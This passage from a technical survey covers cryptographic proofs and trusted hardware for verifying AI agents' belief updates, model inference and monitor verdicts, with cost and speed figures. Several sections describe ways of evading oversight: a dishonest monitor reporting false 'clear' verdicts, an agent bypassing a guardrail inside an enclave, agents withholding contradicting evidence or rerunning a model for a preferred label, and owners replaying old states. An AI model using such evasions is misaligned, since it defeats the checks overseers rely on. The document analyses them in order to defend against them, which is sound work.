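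A PBRC update would probably fall in the same range. Its arithmetic takes a few dozen operations, while RISC Zero uses roughly 29,000 cycles just to start up. Proving an update with one RSA-signed token would take about 14 seconds, or nearly two minutes for an agent in an eight-round discussion. If the router checks the signatures separately, each proof should take between 4 and 7 seconds, and the agent's total would be 30 to 60 seconds.

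The computation is close to that in access control, where an untrusted party also applies a short, deterministic rule, fixed in advance, to signed inputs. But access requests in Prezta are independent of each other, whereas each belief update starts from the last one, so the proof has to include the old state. An agent can also gain by withholding a token that contradicts its preferred hypothesis, while a client that withholds its identity token will normally just be refused. The router therefore has to fix the event before the agent starts proving.

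### Mnemom: proofs for some verdicts and not others

Mnemom, a company that monitors AI agents, uses RISC Zero to prove its judgements about them. Garden describes the scheme in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*. A language model reads an agent's reasoning and lists any concerns with their category and severity. A short deterministic program then turns the list into a verdict of clear, review needed or boundary violation. The proof covers only this second stage, and Garden estimates that it costs about half a cent. Proving the language model's run as well would cost $1,000 or more.

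A proof of a PBRC operator would take just as little computation, and it would not verify any labels a model had assigned to the evidence either.

Mnemom proves every boundary violation and a random 10% of the other verdicts, and it chooses which verdicts to prove after the analysis has finished. A dishonest monitor could protect an agent by reporting a violation as "clear", and a single false "clear" has a 90% chance of escaping proof. Proving every violation therefore mainly protects the monitored agent from false accusations. A PBRC router would have the same problem if it demanded proofs only for updates that change the leading hypothesis, because an agent that wanted to ignore a citation would report no change. Proofs cost half a cent each, so the router could instead demand one whenever an event contains a valid token. Outsiders also have to trust Mnemom to choose its sample fairly,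 unless it draws the sample using randomness it doesn't control.

### ERC-8354: keeping the rule itself secret

PBRC publishes its contracts, but some operators want to hide the rule, since fraudsters could use a published fraud rule to learn how to avoid it. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard also numbered EIP-8354, covers this case. The policy owner publishes only a fingerprint of the policy. Before an agent acts, a policy engine proves that it applied the policy matching that fingerprint to the proposed action and that the result was "allow". The action stays public.

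The proof covers an interpreter, a general program that reads the policy as private data. If every policy had its own circuit, each rule change would require a new verification key on every blockchain that uses the standard. With an interpreter, only the fingerprint changes. Each proof takes more computation than one from a tailored circuit, though Fatonie and colleagues give no timings. A PBRC deployment with many contracts could likewise pass the triggers and weights to one fixed program.

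Other parts of the draft would also carry over. The program must compute the decision rather than accept it as an input. Each verdict names the agent and the action, expires at a set time, and can be used only once. It also distinguishes between a rule that forbade the action, the absence of any rule that allowed it, and a failure to evaluate the policy. PBRC's fallback could use a similar label, because an auditor should respond differently to "no trigger applied" and "the router ran out of time".

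A secret rule makes the proof less meaningful, though, because an owner who commits to a policy of "always allow" can still produce valid proofs. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge this and let the owner show the policy privately to an auditor, who can check it against the published fingerprint. For belief updates, a secret contract would also defeat much of PBRC's purpose, since agents could no longer tell which evidence should change a peer's mind. Publishing the triggers and hiding only a few numerical weights seems a better compromise.

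### One proof for a long chain of updates

An agent that makes 1,000 updates would normally produce 1,000 proofs. Incrementally verifiable computation reduces them to one, which shows that the final state follows from the first by repeated application of the same function. *VeriSBOM* (2026) writes the claim as

$$z_i = f(z_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every step } i$$

In a PBRC chain, f would also take in the fingerprint of each round's event.

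The older method is recursion, in which each proof also proves that the previous proof is valid. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) links an agent's steps this way inside a zkVM. If one step fails, the agent cannot prove any later step, so a PBRC version would need a provable fallback for failed updates. Running a full verifier inside every proof also requires a lot of computation.

Folding avoids most of that cost by merging the constraints of two steps into one set and postponing the actual proof until the end. Suppose step 1 contains the constraint a₁ × b₁ = c₁ and step 2 contains a₂ × b₂ = c₂. Simply adding them doesn't work, because multiplying the sums produces cross terms. Nova, the first folding scheme, therefore uses a looser form of constraint, a × b = u × c + e, where an ordinary constraint has u = 1 and e = 0. With a random number r, the merged values are

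$$a = a_1 + r a_2,\quad b = b_1 + r b_2,\quad c = c_1 + r c_2,\quad u = 1 + r,\quad e = r\,(a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1 - c_1 - c_2)$$

For example, merging 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20 with r = 10 gives 42 × 53 = 11 × 206 − 40, and both sides equal 2,226. If the agent had claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, the right side would be 2,326 and the check would fail. The agent must commit to the bracketed term before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose a value that makes the two sides match. After that commitment, a false constraint can pass the check for at most two of the astronomically many possible values of r. The agent merges each new step into the running total in a similar way.

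*Proof of Source of Funds* (2026) reports the time per step for Nova in a system that traces the past transfers of cryptocurrency funds. Each step checks a signature and a transfer's place in the blockchain, which takes 6.64 million constraints. Adding a step takes about 1.8 seconds if the parameters are already generated, but the total was 120 to 134 seconds when the software had to generate them first. A single Groth16 proof with room for eight transfers takes about 37 seconds, and the user has to redo it after every new transfer.

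If the time fell in proportion to the number of constraints, a belief update with one SHA3 hash would take about 40 milliseconds per step. It would actually take longer, because each fold also adds a fixed amount of time. Every step has to use the same function, so the circuit must contain the fallback and all the triggered operators and then select one result. *zkStruDul* (2025) explains that a proof must include the computation for every possible branch whenever the choice of branch has to stay hidden. The extra operators add only a few hundred constraints, but even a fallback round with no evidence would include the computation for a signature check.

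*Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) criticises folding as sequential and badly suited to large inputs. Being sequential hardly matters here, since belief updates happen one after another anyway, but input size would matter in rounds with hundreds of tokens. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) supplies theory for chains whose steps use signed answers from an outside source, which are close to evidence tokens. In its construction, proof length grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

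Folding helps an auditor who checks once after 1,000 updates much more than a router that has to accept or reject each one. The running total is not yet a short proof, so the agent would have to finish a proof every round to give the router assurance every round, and much of the saving would disappear.

### When the inputs need to be hidden

Many applications need only a succinct proof, one that is short and quick to verify but may leak information about the inputs. In Prezta, for example, Wei and colleagues rely on the proof being sound and short, and they point out that the name "zkVM" doesn't guarantee zero knowledge. A succinct proof is enough for a PBRC router that is allowed to read the belief state and the tokens but can't run the operator, or for an auditor who wants to check a long public log without replaying it.

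The proof system must hide its inputs if the operator uses confidential figures, such as a hospital's patient records, or if an agent must keep its exact belief from its peers, as a negotiator might. Seven of the 15 systems in *Benchmarks Report* don't hide the inputs. Only two, ProveKit and Ligetron, combine hiding with the usual 128-bit security level and resistance to quantum computers. ProveKit takes 2.35 seconds to prove one ECDSA signature, and Ligetron takes 6.59 seconds to verify its proof of one.

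Confidential inputs also restrict where the proving can happen. An agent on a small device could send the job to a powerful server, which could not forge a result but would receive every input, including the patient records. The hospital would have to run the prover on its own machines or split the work among several servers so that none of them receives the complete inputs.

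## Zero-knowledge proofs when the operator is a language model

The log-odds update takes only 97 constraints to prove because its inputs are already numbers, but evidence often arrives as text. In the running example, the agent receives a passage from a cited source, and the passage must be labeled as supporting or contradicting the news claim before the operator can multiply or divide the odds by four. If the contract assigns the labeling to a language model, the model's run becomes part of the operator. The label then affects the result more than the arithmetic that follows, since "contradicts" lowers a belief of 59% to 26% and "supports" raises it to 85%.

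A model can also do more of the update, either by scoring every hypothesis in light of the evidence, so that its scores become the new belief state, or by drafting the change itself, as in EB-MAS. A proof is for cases where the router can't repeat the run, for instance because it lacks the weights or a graphics processor (GPU). The proof has to cover the model's arithmetic, and one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) takes on the order of 10¹³ multiplications (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

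### How to prove a model run

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, and between these multiplications it applies non-linear functions such as exponentials and square roots.

The model's owner commits to the weights once, and the contract lists the resulting fingerprint. In every later proof, the prover opens the fingerprint at random points to show that it used the committed weights. The time this step takes hardly depends on how much text the model reads. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning steps for a 7-billion-parameter model, it took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 text tokens or 2,048. The step would probably take nearly as long for a prompt that asks for a label on one short passage as for a long document.

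For the multiplications, most provers of large models use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose one entry of a matrix product is 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. The prover labels the four positions with two binary digits, x and y, and writes the factors as formulas:

$$A(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y, \qquad B(x,y) = 5 + 2x + y$$

The two sides then proceed as follows:

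1. The prover adds up A × B over y only, which leaves a polynomial in x, and sends g(x) = 17 + 28x + 8x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 3, and computes g(3) = 173. The prover now has to show that the two terms with x = 3 sum to 173.
3. The prover sends h(y) = 77 + 18y + y². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 77 + 96 = 173.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and computes h(5) = 192. One multiplication settles the matter, since A(3,5) = 12, B(3,5) = 16 and 12 × 16 = 192.

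A prover that claimed 71 would have to send a different polynomial in step 1, and two different polynomials of this degree agree at at most two values of x. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime and draw x from a very large range, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

If A holds weights, the verifier gets A(3,5) from the commitment. B holds the output of the previous layer, so B(3,5) = 16 becomes a new claim about that layer, and the prover proves it in the same way. This repeats for each earlier layer until the claim is about the input text, which the verifier can check directly.

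Non-linear functions would take many constraints to express as arithmetic, so the prover looks them up. A fixed table lists every valid pair of input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. One common method compresses each pair into a single number and tests an equation at a random point z:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{z - a_i} = \sum_v \frac{m_v}{z - v}$$

Here the aᵢ are the pairs the run used, v ranges over the rows of the table, and m_v is the number of times the run used row v. If a pair is missing from the table, its fraction on the left has no match on the right, so the two sides differ at almost every z.

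These methods require little work from the verifier but a great deal from the prover, because the prover must account for every intermediate value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups for one run of a 32-billion-parameter model over 16,384 text tokens. This is too much data to fit in the machine's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

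A contract may also replace its model from time to time, and a prover written for one architecture may not work for the next. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building full-model proofs from reusable parts, one for each basic operation.

### zkAgent: proving a whole transcript

An agent often makes more than one model call per update. To judge a citation, it might search for the source, read the page, run a second query and then choose a label. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves such a run from start to finish. It addresses the case where a provider runs the model and some of the tools, and the user can't see whether the provider used the advertised model or made up a search result.

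zkAgent's proof covers the conversion of text tokens into numbers, their positions, all the model's layers, and the decoding rule that selects each next text token. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems proved only the layers, and only for a single inference. zkAgent also ties each tool result to its origin with a smaller proof. For a result from a website, a zkTLS proof shows that the named server sent it over an encrypted connection. For a result from a program, a zkVM proof shows that the program ran correctly. zkTLS proofs could help PBRC with tools that don't sign their output by turning ordinary web pages into evidence tokens.

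Wang and colleagues avoid a separate proof for every text token (word fragment) by proving a single pass over the finished transcript. A causal mask lets the model use only earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, so this pass reproduces its prediction at every position. The prover also shows that each token the model wrote is the one the decoding rule selects. With a separate proof for each token, the prover would have to process 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions for a 512-token transcript, instead of 512.

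The single pass must also round numbers exactly as the original generation did. If the rounding scale depended on the text, a later word could change how the prover rounds the numbers for an earlier word, and the pass would no longer match the generation. zkAgent avoids this by setting its scales from the weights alone. Wang and colleagues describe the scheme as unconditionally complete, meaning that an honest prover can always finish a proof.

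On GPT-2, a model from 2019, they prove a 512-token transcript in 0.40 seconds per text token. That is 767 times faster than the method in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), and verification drops from 4,361 seconds to 0.42 seconds. A later version of their paper, cited by Xia and colleagues, gives about 0.30 seconds per text token on a CPU server. A real coding-assistant run took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify.

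A router could easily handle that verification time. If each of the 200 updates in Alqithami's 25-agent experiment needed a proof like the coding assistant's, the router would spend 56 seconds checking them all, but a single prover would need about five and a half hours to produce them. Labelling one passage should take a much shorter transcript than a coding task. An agent could also produce a single proof of its entire eight-round transcript at the end, but, as with folding, that would help a later auditor more than the router.

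### What full proofs cost

zkLLM showed in 2024 that a full pass of a 13-billion-parameter model was provable in under 15 minutes. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, certify every text token of a reply, though for much smaller models. In the second half of 2026, three provers reached models of the size that companies deploy: one from the company Attestable, FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg's Sable.

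The table gives the builders' own figures, with speeds converted to text tokens proved per second. The A100, H100 and RTX PRO 6000 are Nvidia GPUs.

| System | Model | Text tokens per sequence | Hardware | Proved per second | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | one A100 | 2.6 (803 s in total) | yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | whole reply, length varies | CPU server | 2.9 | yes |
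| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | whole reply, length varies | CPU server | 1.4 | yes |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | CPU server | 2.5 to 3.3 | yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 16,000 | one H100 | 53 | claimed |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion active) | 1,024, in batches of 24 | one H100 | 111 | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | one RTX PRO 6000 | 44 (92.5 s in total) | no |
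| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | one RTX PRO 6000 | 41 (398 s in total) | no |

zkAgent's advantage is its coverage of tools and decoding, since Sable proves text about 15 times as fast with a model some 250 times as large. Part of that gap comes from the hardware. DeepProve can also split its work among several machines, which raises its rate to 1,855 text tokens per minute, or 31 per second.

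FlashProve has the highest rate, but by default each of its proofs checks only one text token, the most likely one to follow a window of up to 1,024 tokens. At 111 text tokens per second, a full batch of 24 windows takes nearly four minutes. Solberg describes an optional policy that checks every text token of a reply against a looser criterion. The default could be enough for a belief update if the model answers with a single-token label and the passage is short. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the whole reply would need a proof, which Sable provides.

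Attestable's result is harder to assess. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the company's launch, quotes a technical post that calls the benchmarks alpha results and omits the proof system and the total proving time. The reported speed is more believable because Sable, whose code is public, comes close to it. Sable proves four sequences of 4,096 text tokens at 65 tokens per second, and Attestable reports 77 for four sequences of about that length. Attestable also reports much smaller proofs, at 4 to 8 mebibytes, which take 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to verify. A Sable proof for 4,096 text tokens is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to verify on one CPU core. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes.

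Solberg puts Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times the computation it proves, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's at 71 to 93 times. The two ratios have different baselines. Song divides by the time a production system takes to read the prompt, while Solberg divides by the running time of Sable's own integer engine. That engine takes 2.7 times as long to read a prompt as an ordinary 8-bit engine, which makes Sable's overhead look smaller.

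Solberg's cost figure is 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 text tokens. Garden had estimated that proving the language model's part of a Mnemom verdict would cost $1,000 or more. The figures are for different models, and Sable doesn't hide the weights, but cost alone no longer rules out a full proof for an occasional important update.

Outside tests of the older systems gave mixed results. Xia and colleagues ran the public zkLLM code on an A100 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 text tokens. One layer took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as the ordinary computation, and they extrapolated to 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers. That is nearly twice the 803 seconds reported for a model almost twice as large. They used a reworked release and a different version of the GPU, so they don't consider this a strict replication. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*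 (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, about a quarter of their estimate for a model of the same size.

Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve at 57 text tokens per minute, close to the 64 its builders reported for the same settings. On a GPU, the same 270-million-parameter model took 270 seconds for a prompt of 64 text tokens and 1,278 seconds for one of 1,024. The longer prompt had sixteen times as many tokens but took less than five times as long, so the short prompts that labelling needs take more time per token. DeepProve also needed 295 to 460 seconds of one-off setup and failed to run a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration Xia and colleagues tried.

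The number of proofs needed depends on the model's input. If the input is only the claim, the passage and a fixed instruction, the label is the same for every agent. Alqithami's experiment has five evidence tokens, so five proofs could cover all 25 agents for all eight rounds, for about 32 cents at Sable's price. If the input also includes each agent's current belief, each of the 200 updates needs its own proof, which would cost about $13 in total and occupy one GPU for five hours. A contract that requires proofs should therefore use the model only to label the evidence and compute the rest of the update with ordinary arithmetic.

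### Why most systems prove an integer version of the model

AI services normally compute in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order depends on the software and on how many requests the machine processes together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers between runs.

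A proof needs one exact result for each input. The constraints could in principle reproduce every floating-point rounding, but Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) find in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Most builders instead convert the model to use only whole numbers, fixed rounding rules and lookup tables, and prove the converted version. Attestable says it keeps floating point for the non-linear functions and converts only the matrix products.

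The integer version is a slightly different model. On Wikipedia text, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from that of the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on whole tasks is smaller. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models lose 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 1.4 to 1.7 on school mathematics problems. Ordinary 8-bit floating-point versions lose at most half a point on either.

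More precision in the right places recovers some of this loss. In tests on nine models, Yoon and colleagues found that rounding the intermediate values does more harm than rounding the weights, and that in several large models much of the loss comes from the lookup table for inverse square roots. Enlarging only that table nearly restored the original performance. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg attributes about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers in the attention step. Using 12 bits there would recover that third, but Solberg estimates it would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 text tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

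### An honest agent near a tie

When the output is a label, small numerical differences can change it, because the model picks the highest-scoring label however small its lead. Solberg measured the gap in log-probability between the best and second-best answers on MMLU questions. The median gap ranged from 5.6 to 8.3 across three models, and the integer versions were off by about 2. An error of 2 can overturn a label to which the original model gave seven times the probability of its rival.

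Suppose an honest agent runs the ordinary floating-point model, which labels the citation "contradicts" by a narrow margin, and the agent reports 26%. The integer version labels it "supports", which leads to 85%, so the agent can't prove its report. Song makes the same point about commercial AI services, where an honest provider has no valid proof to offer when its floating-point run diverges from the integer model, as happens on long texts and near ties. In PBRC, the router would apply the fallback and store 58%, so a genuine citation would have almost no effect. A router that treated a missing proof as evidence of cheating would punish an honest agent. If the model's inputs are confidential, the failure also reveals a little about them, because outsiders can infer that the label was close.

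The contract can prevent this by naming the integer version as the operator, so that the agent runs it from the start. "Supports" is then the agreed answer, and the agent can prove 85%, even though the original model would have disagreed. Solberg built an engine that runs Sable's integer version exactly. For a single request, it writes slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit engine but reads prompts more slowly. The reading speed matters more here because the output is one word, so most of the work is reading the passage. The contract should also require the model to choose the most likely label, or fix the random seed in advance. Otherwise, an agent could repeat the run until it got the label it preferred.

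An agent that runs the agreed version must also be able to finish the proof on any input. Sable's integer function is undefined for some extreme internal values, and the prover would have to stop if one occurred. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 adversarial sequences, but these tests can't rule one out.

The operator itself can make ties less important. With two hard labels, a tiny difference in scores can change the odds by a factor of 16, because the operator either divides or multiplies them by four. The contract could make the weight depend on the two label probabilities instead:

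$$w = (p_{\text{supports}} - p_{\text{contradicts}}) \log 4$$

A split of 52% to 48% would then raise the odds by only about 6%. Even if the integer version's gap between the labels were off by 2, the odds would change by a factor of at most 3.6.

Song proposes keeping the floating-point run and checking randomly chosen parts of it within rounding tolerances, so an honest run never has to match an integer version.

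### What a valid proof certifies

A proof certifies only the relation that its constraints encode. For the label "contradicts", it certifies that the integer version of the model, with the committed weights, outputs that label when given this passage and this instruction. The contract has to fix the instruction as well as the weights, because the same model might label the same passage differently if the instruction were reworded.

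The proof does not show that the committed model labels evidence well. Almost half of the "supports" and "contradicts" labels in Alqithami's test on scientific claims were wrong, and proofs of those runs would still have been valid.

When the weights are hidden, the fingerprint shows that the same model ran every time, but outsiders can't tell how accurate that model is. The parties could find out by agreeing on a set of passages with known labels and asking the owner to prove the model's answer to each one against the fingerprint in the contract. With 400 passages, they could measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about four percentage points. They would have to test the integer version specified in the contract, because benchmark scores for the floating-point original don't reflect errors added by the conversion.

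## Running the operator inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. It runs ordinary compiled code, which can use floating point, so nobody has to convert the model to integers. The router trusts the result because the chip has signed a statement of which program is running, and nobody checks the arithmetic. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. For belief updates, these would be the agent's owner, a manufacturer such as Intel, and the parties to the contract.

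### A small router on the agent's machine

The parties put a small router inside a protected area, or enclave, on the agent's own machine. It holds the contract, the agent's current belief state and the operator, and works as follows:

1. The owner loads the program and the hardware hashes it. This hash is the program's measurement. The contract lists the expected value, which anyone can compute from the published code if compiling it always gives the same file.
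2. The enclave creates a pair of signing keys and asks the chip for an attestation report. The report contains the measurement, a fingerprint of the enclave's public key, and a random number that the router has just sent. The chip signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The router checks the certificates, the measurement and the random number, and stores the enclave's public key.
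4. If the operator needs confidential data, its holder (a hospital, say) makes the same checks and then releases the decryption key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
5. In each round, the router signs the event and the round number and sends them to the enclave. The enclave checks that signature, validates the tokens, selects the trigger and runs the operator. In the running example, the citation arrives and 59% becomes 26%.
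6. The enclave signs the new state, or a fingerprint of it if the state is confidential, along with the round number and fingerprints of the event and the previous state.
7. The router checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its own records.

Step 7 requires one signature check, which takes roughly 50 to 90 microseconds whether the operator is a line of arithmetic or a large language model.

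The owner still controls the machine's power and network, and can keep the agent from taking in a citation by blocking the message or turning the machine off for that round. The router should therefore keep any unanswered event in a queue and reject any later state that doesn't account for it.

### A measured example: proof-of-guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with nearly the same structure. A developer offers a private agent as an online service and claims that a public safety filter, the guardrail, checks every response. To prove this, the developer runs an open-source wrapper containing the guardrail in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's isolated environment. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave after the measurement. For each response, the wrapper obtains a signed document containing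 the measurement and a hash of the request and response. To adapt this to PBRC, the operator would take the guardrail's place, and the hash would cover the event, the old state and the new state.

They tested an agent that used GPT-5.1, with one guardrail for unsafe content (Llama Guard 3) and another for factual errors (Loki).

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms |
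| Response to a chat prompt | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms |
| Response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms |
| Producing the attestation | none | 98 ms |
| Verifying it | none | 5 ms |

The slowdown of 25% to 38% comes from encryption and the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. A log-odds operator calls no outside model, so producing the attestation would account for most of its delay. The enclave also needed a larger machine, because all its software has to fit in memory. That machine costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that can run the agent. Giving each of the 25 agents in Alqithami's experiment its own machine would cost $4.80 an hour.

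Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. These trials confirm that the software makes the comparisons it should, but they did not include attacks on the hardware.

A valid document doesn't show that the guardrail's verdict was right, and Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a developer can also search for inputs that fool it, and an agent could do the same with a labelling model named in a public contract. The private agent also runs inside the enclave unmeasured, so it can bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper lets it execute commands. PBRC can avoid this problem by keeping the agent outside the enclave and passing in only its messages.

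### Attesting once per session

Proof-of-guardrail produces a new attestation for every response. This is wasteful for a small operator, since 200 updates would need about 20 seconds of attestation. In the seven steps above, the chip attests the enclave's signing key once, and the enclave then signs each update with that key.

Omega, the subject of Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, also sets up trust once per user. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, a TEE that protects a complete operating system, and connects it to an H100 GPU in confidential mode. The user checks a report on both and agrees on an encryption key with Omega, and later requests use that key. Bodea and colleagues timed the separate stages on an AMD server:

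| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting an ordinary virtual machine | 6.5 s |
| Starting a confidential one | 18.1 s |
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 s |
| Attesting the language model | 15.6 s |
| Attesting the agent | 1.6 s |
| Attesting one input and output | 0.2 s |

Omega takes about 44 seconds to set up a session with a language model if nothing is cached. Once the confidential machine is running, another agent starts in about a tenth of a second. Attestation can be faster on other systems. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports 1.18 seconds to attest an Intel machine, an H200 GPU and the application together.

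A small operator needs no model, so setting it up on Omega would take about 28 seconds, or less without a GPU. An agent that starts a new machine for one eight-round discussion would spend 3.5 seconds per update on set-up, not much less than the 4 to 7 seconds estimated earlier for a zkVM proof. Spread over 1,000 updates, set-up would add 28 milliseconds to each, so TEEs suit agents that stay online.

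Some contracts might require a fresh attestation from time to time, for instance to confirm that the machine hasn't restarted with different software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) measured the slowdown from frequent attestation of agents on high-performance computers. Attesting every second slowed a mixed workload by 1.1% with ten agents and by 4% with 500, and detected a change after half a second.

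### Running a language model inside

When the operator is a language model, every update takes a full model run, so the slowdown of each run matters more than the set-up time. This slowdown is modest on CPUs. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in two kinds of Intel TEE. SGX, which protects a single application, slowed it by 4.8% to 6.2%. TDX, which protects a virtual machine, slowed it by 5.5% to 10.7%, though part of that came from virtualisation rather than the security features. When the model ran across two processors, TDX slowed it by 12% to 24%, partly because the hardware has to encrypt all traffic between them.

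Results for Nvidia's GPUs vary much more. The table includes measurements from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

| GPU and model | Throughput lost | Extra delay before the first token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 2 | 4–8% | not given | Chrapek and colleagues |
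| H100, Llama 3.1 8B | under 3% | 40% (9 ms) | Bodea and colleagues |
| H100, Mistral 7B | 15% | 22% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| H100, Qwen3 30B | 17% | 28% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| B200, Qwen3 8B, standard software | 34–39% | 58% at the highest load | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, Nemotron 3 Super 120B, tuned software | about 3% | 4–10% | Asad and Grunseid |

The large differences on the B200 come from communication, since the GPU's own arithmetic hardly slows down. In confidential mode, each command the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends 181 commands for each step of text generation. It took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, but only 4% longer once they bundled the commands into one. Confidential mode also prevents standard software from reading each new token back from the GPU while the next step is running.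 A software patch restores this overlap, and in their main test of a 72-billion-parameter model with the patch, the slowdown was under 1%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, apparently a vendor in this market, so the higher figures from Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla, are the safer basis for planning.

For a one-word label, the delay before the first token matters most, but the number of GPUs the model occupies also matters. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s, confidential mode added about 14% overhead for replies of 256 tokens and about 1% for replies of 2,048. Reading the prompt produces a lot of encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and the resulting overhead is a larger share of the total when the reply is short. A contract should therefore specify a labelling model that fits on one GPU. Confidential mode also slows the loading of weights from 51.6 gigabytes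 per second to 3.5. A 32-gigabyte model would take about 9 seconds to load, but this happens only once per session.

Even the highest overhead in the table is far below that of a full cryptographic proof, which ranged from about 40 to 250 times the ordinary computation in the measurements described earlier. A TEE also solves the problem of the honest agent whose top labels are nearly tied, because the enclave signs the label from the floating-point run and there is no second version of the model that could produce a different label.

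Companies can already rent this hardware from the large cloud providers. In *Trust, but Verify* (April 2025), Yuan, Campoy and colleagues still judged TEEs unready for large-scale AI, partly because they could halve CPU performance and few GPUs supported them. The measurements above largely answer the speed objection, and Nvidia has since released more GPUs with a confidential mode. They also objected that a server could run the right model in an enclave but answer requests with something else. Signing each output together with its input, as Jin and colleagues do, prevents this.

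### Restoring an old state

An enclave loses its memory when the machine restarts. To keep the belief state, it encrypts (seals) a copy with a key that only the same program on the same chip can obtain, and stores that copy on the owner's disk. The owner can't read or change the sealed copy but can keep old ones.

Suppose the citation lowers the agent's belief from 59% to 26%. The owner then restarts the machine and supplies the file from before the citation arrived, so the enclave starts again from 59%. If a supporting token arrives next, the enclave computes 85% instead of the correct 59%. The measurement, attestation and signature are all still genuine. If the operator is a language model whose output varies between runs, the owner can also restore the old state repeatedly until the model gives the label the owner prefers.

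The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up and that the owner can't reset. The enclave writes the next value into the sealed file, raises the counter, and only then releases the signed state. After a restart, it rejects any file whose number is lower than the counter's. Omega numbers the entries in its agents' long-term memory this way.

A counter delays every update. Counters in a chip's permanent memory tend to be slow and wear out with use. A counter on other servers requires a network round trip, typically about a millisecond within a data centre, and adds servers that the parties must trust. Both delays are long compared with a 49-operation update but short compared with a model call.

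PBRC can often do without a counter because the router, which is outside the machine, already sees every update. Each signed state includes the previous state's fingerprint, so if the router stores the latest fingerprint, it can reject a state that follows from an older one. This takes 32 bytes of storage per agent and one comparison per update.

Without a shared router, the other agents can keep these records. With 25 agents and eight rounds, each agent would send a fingerprint and a signature to 24 peers per round. That makes 4,800 messages, about 460 kilobytes of data, and less than half a second of signature checking in total. The peers also have to compare records, because otherwise an owner could run two copies of the enclave and show 26% to one peer and 59% to another.

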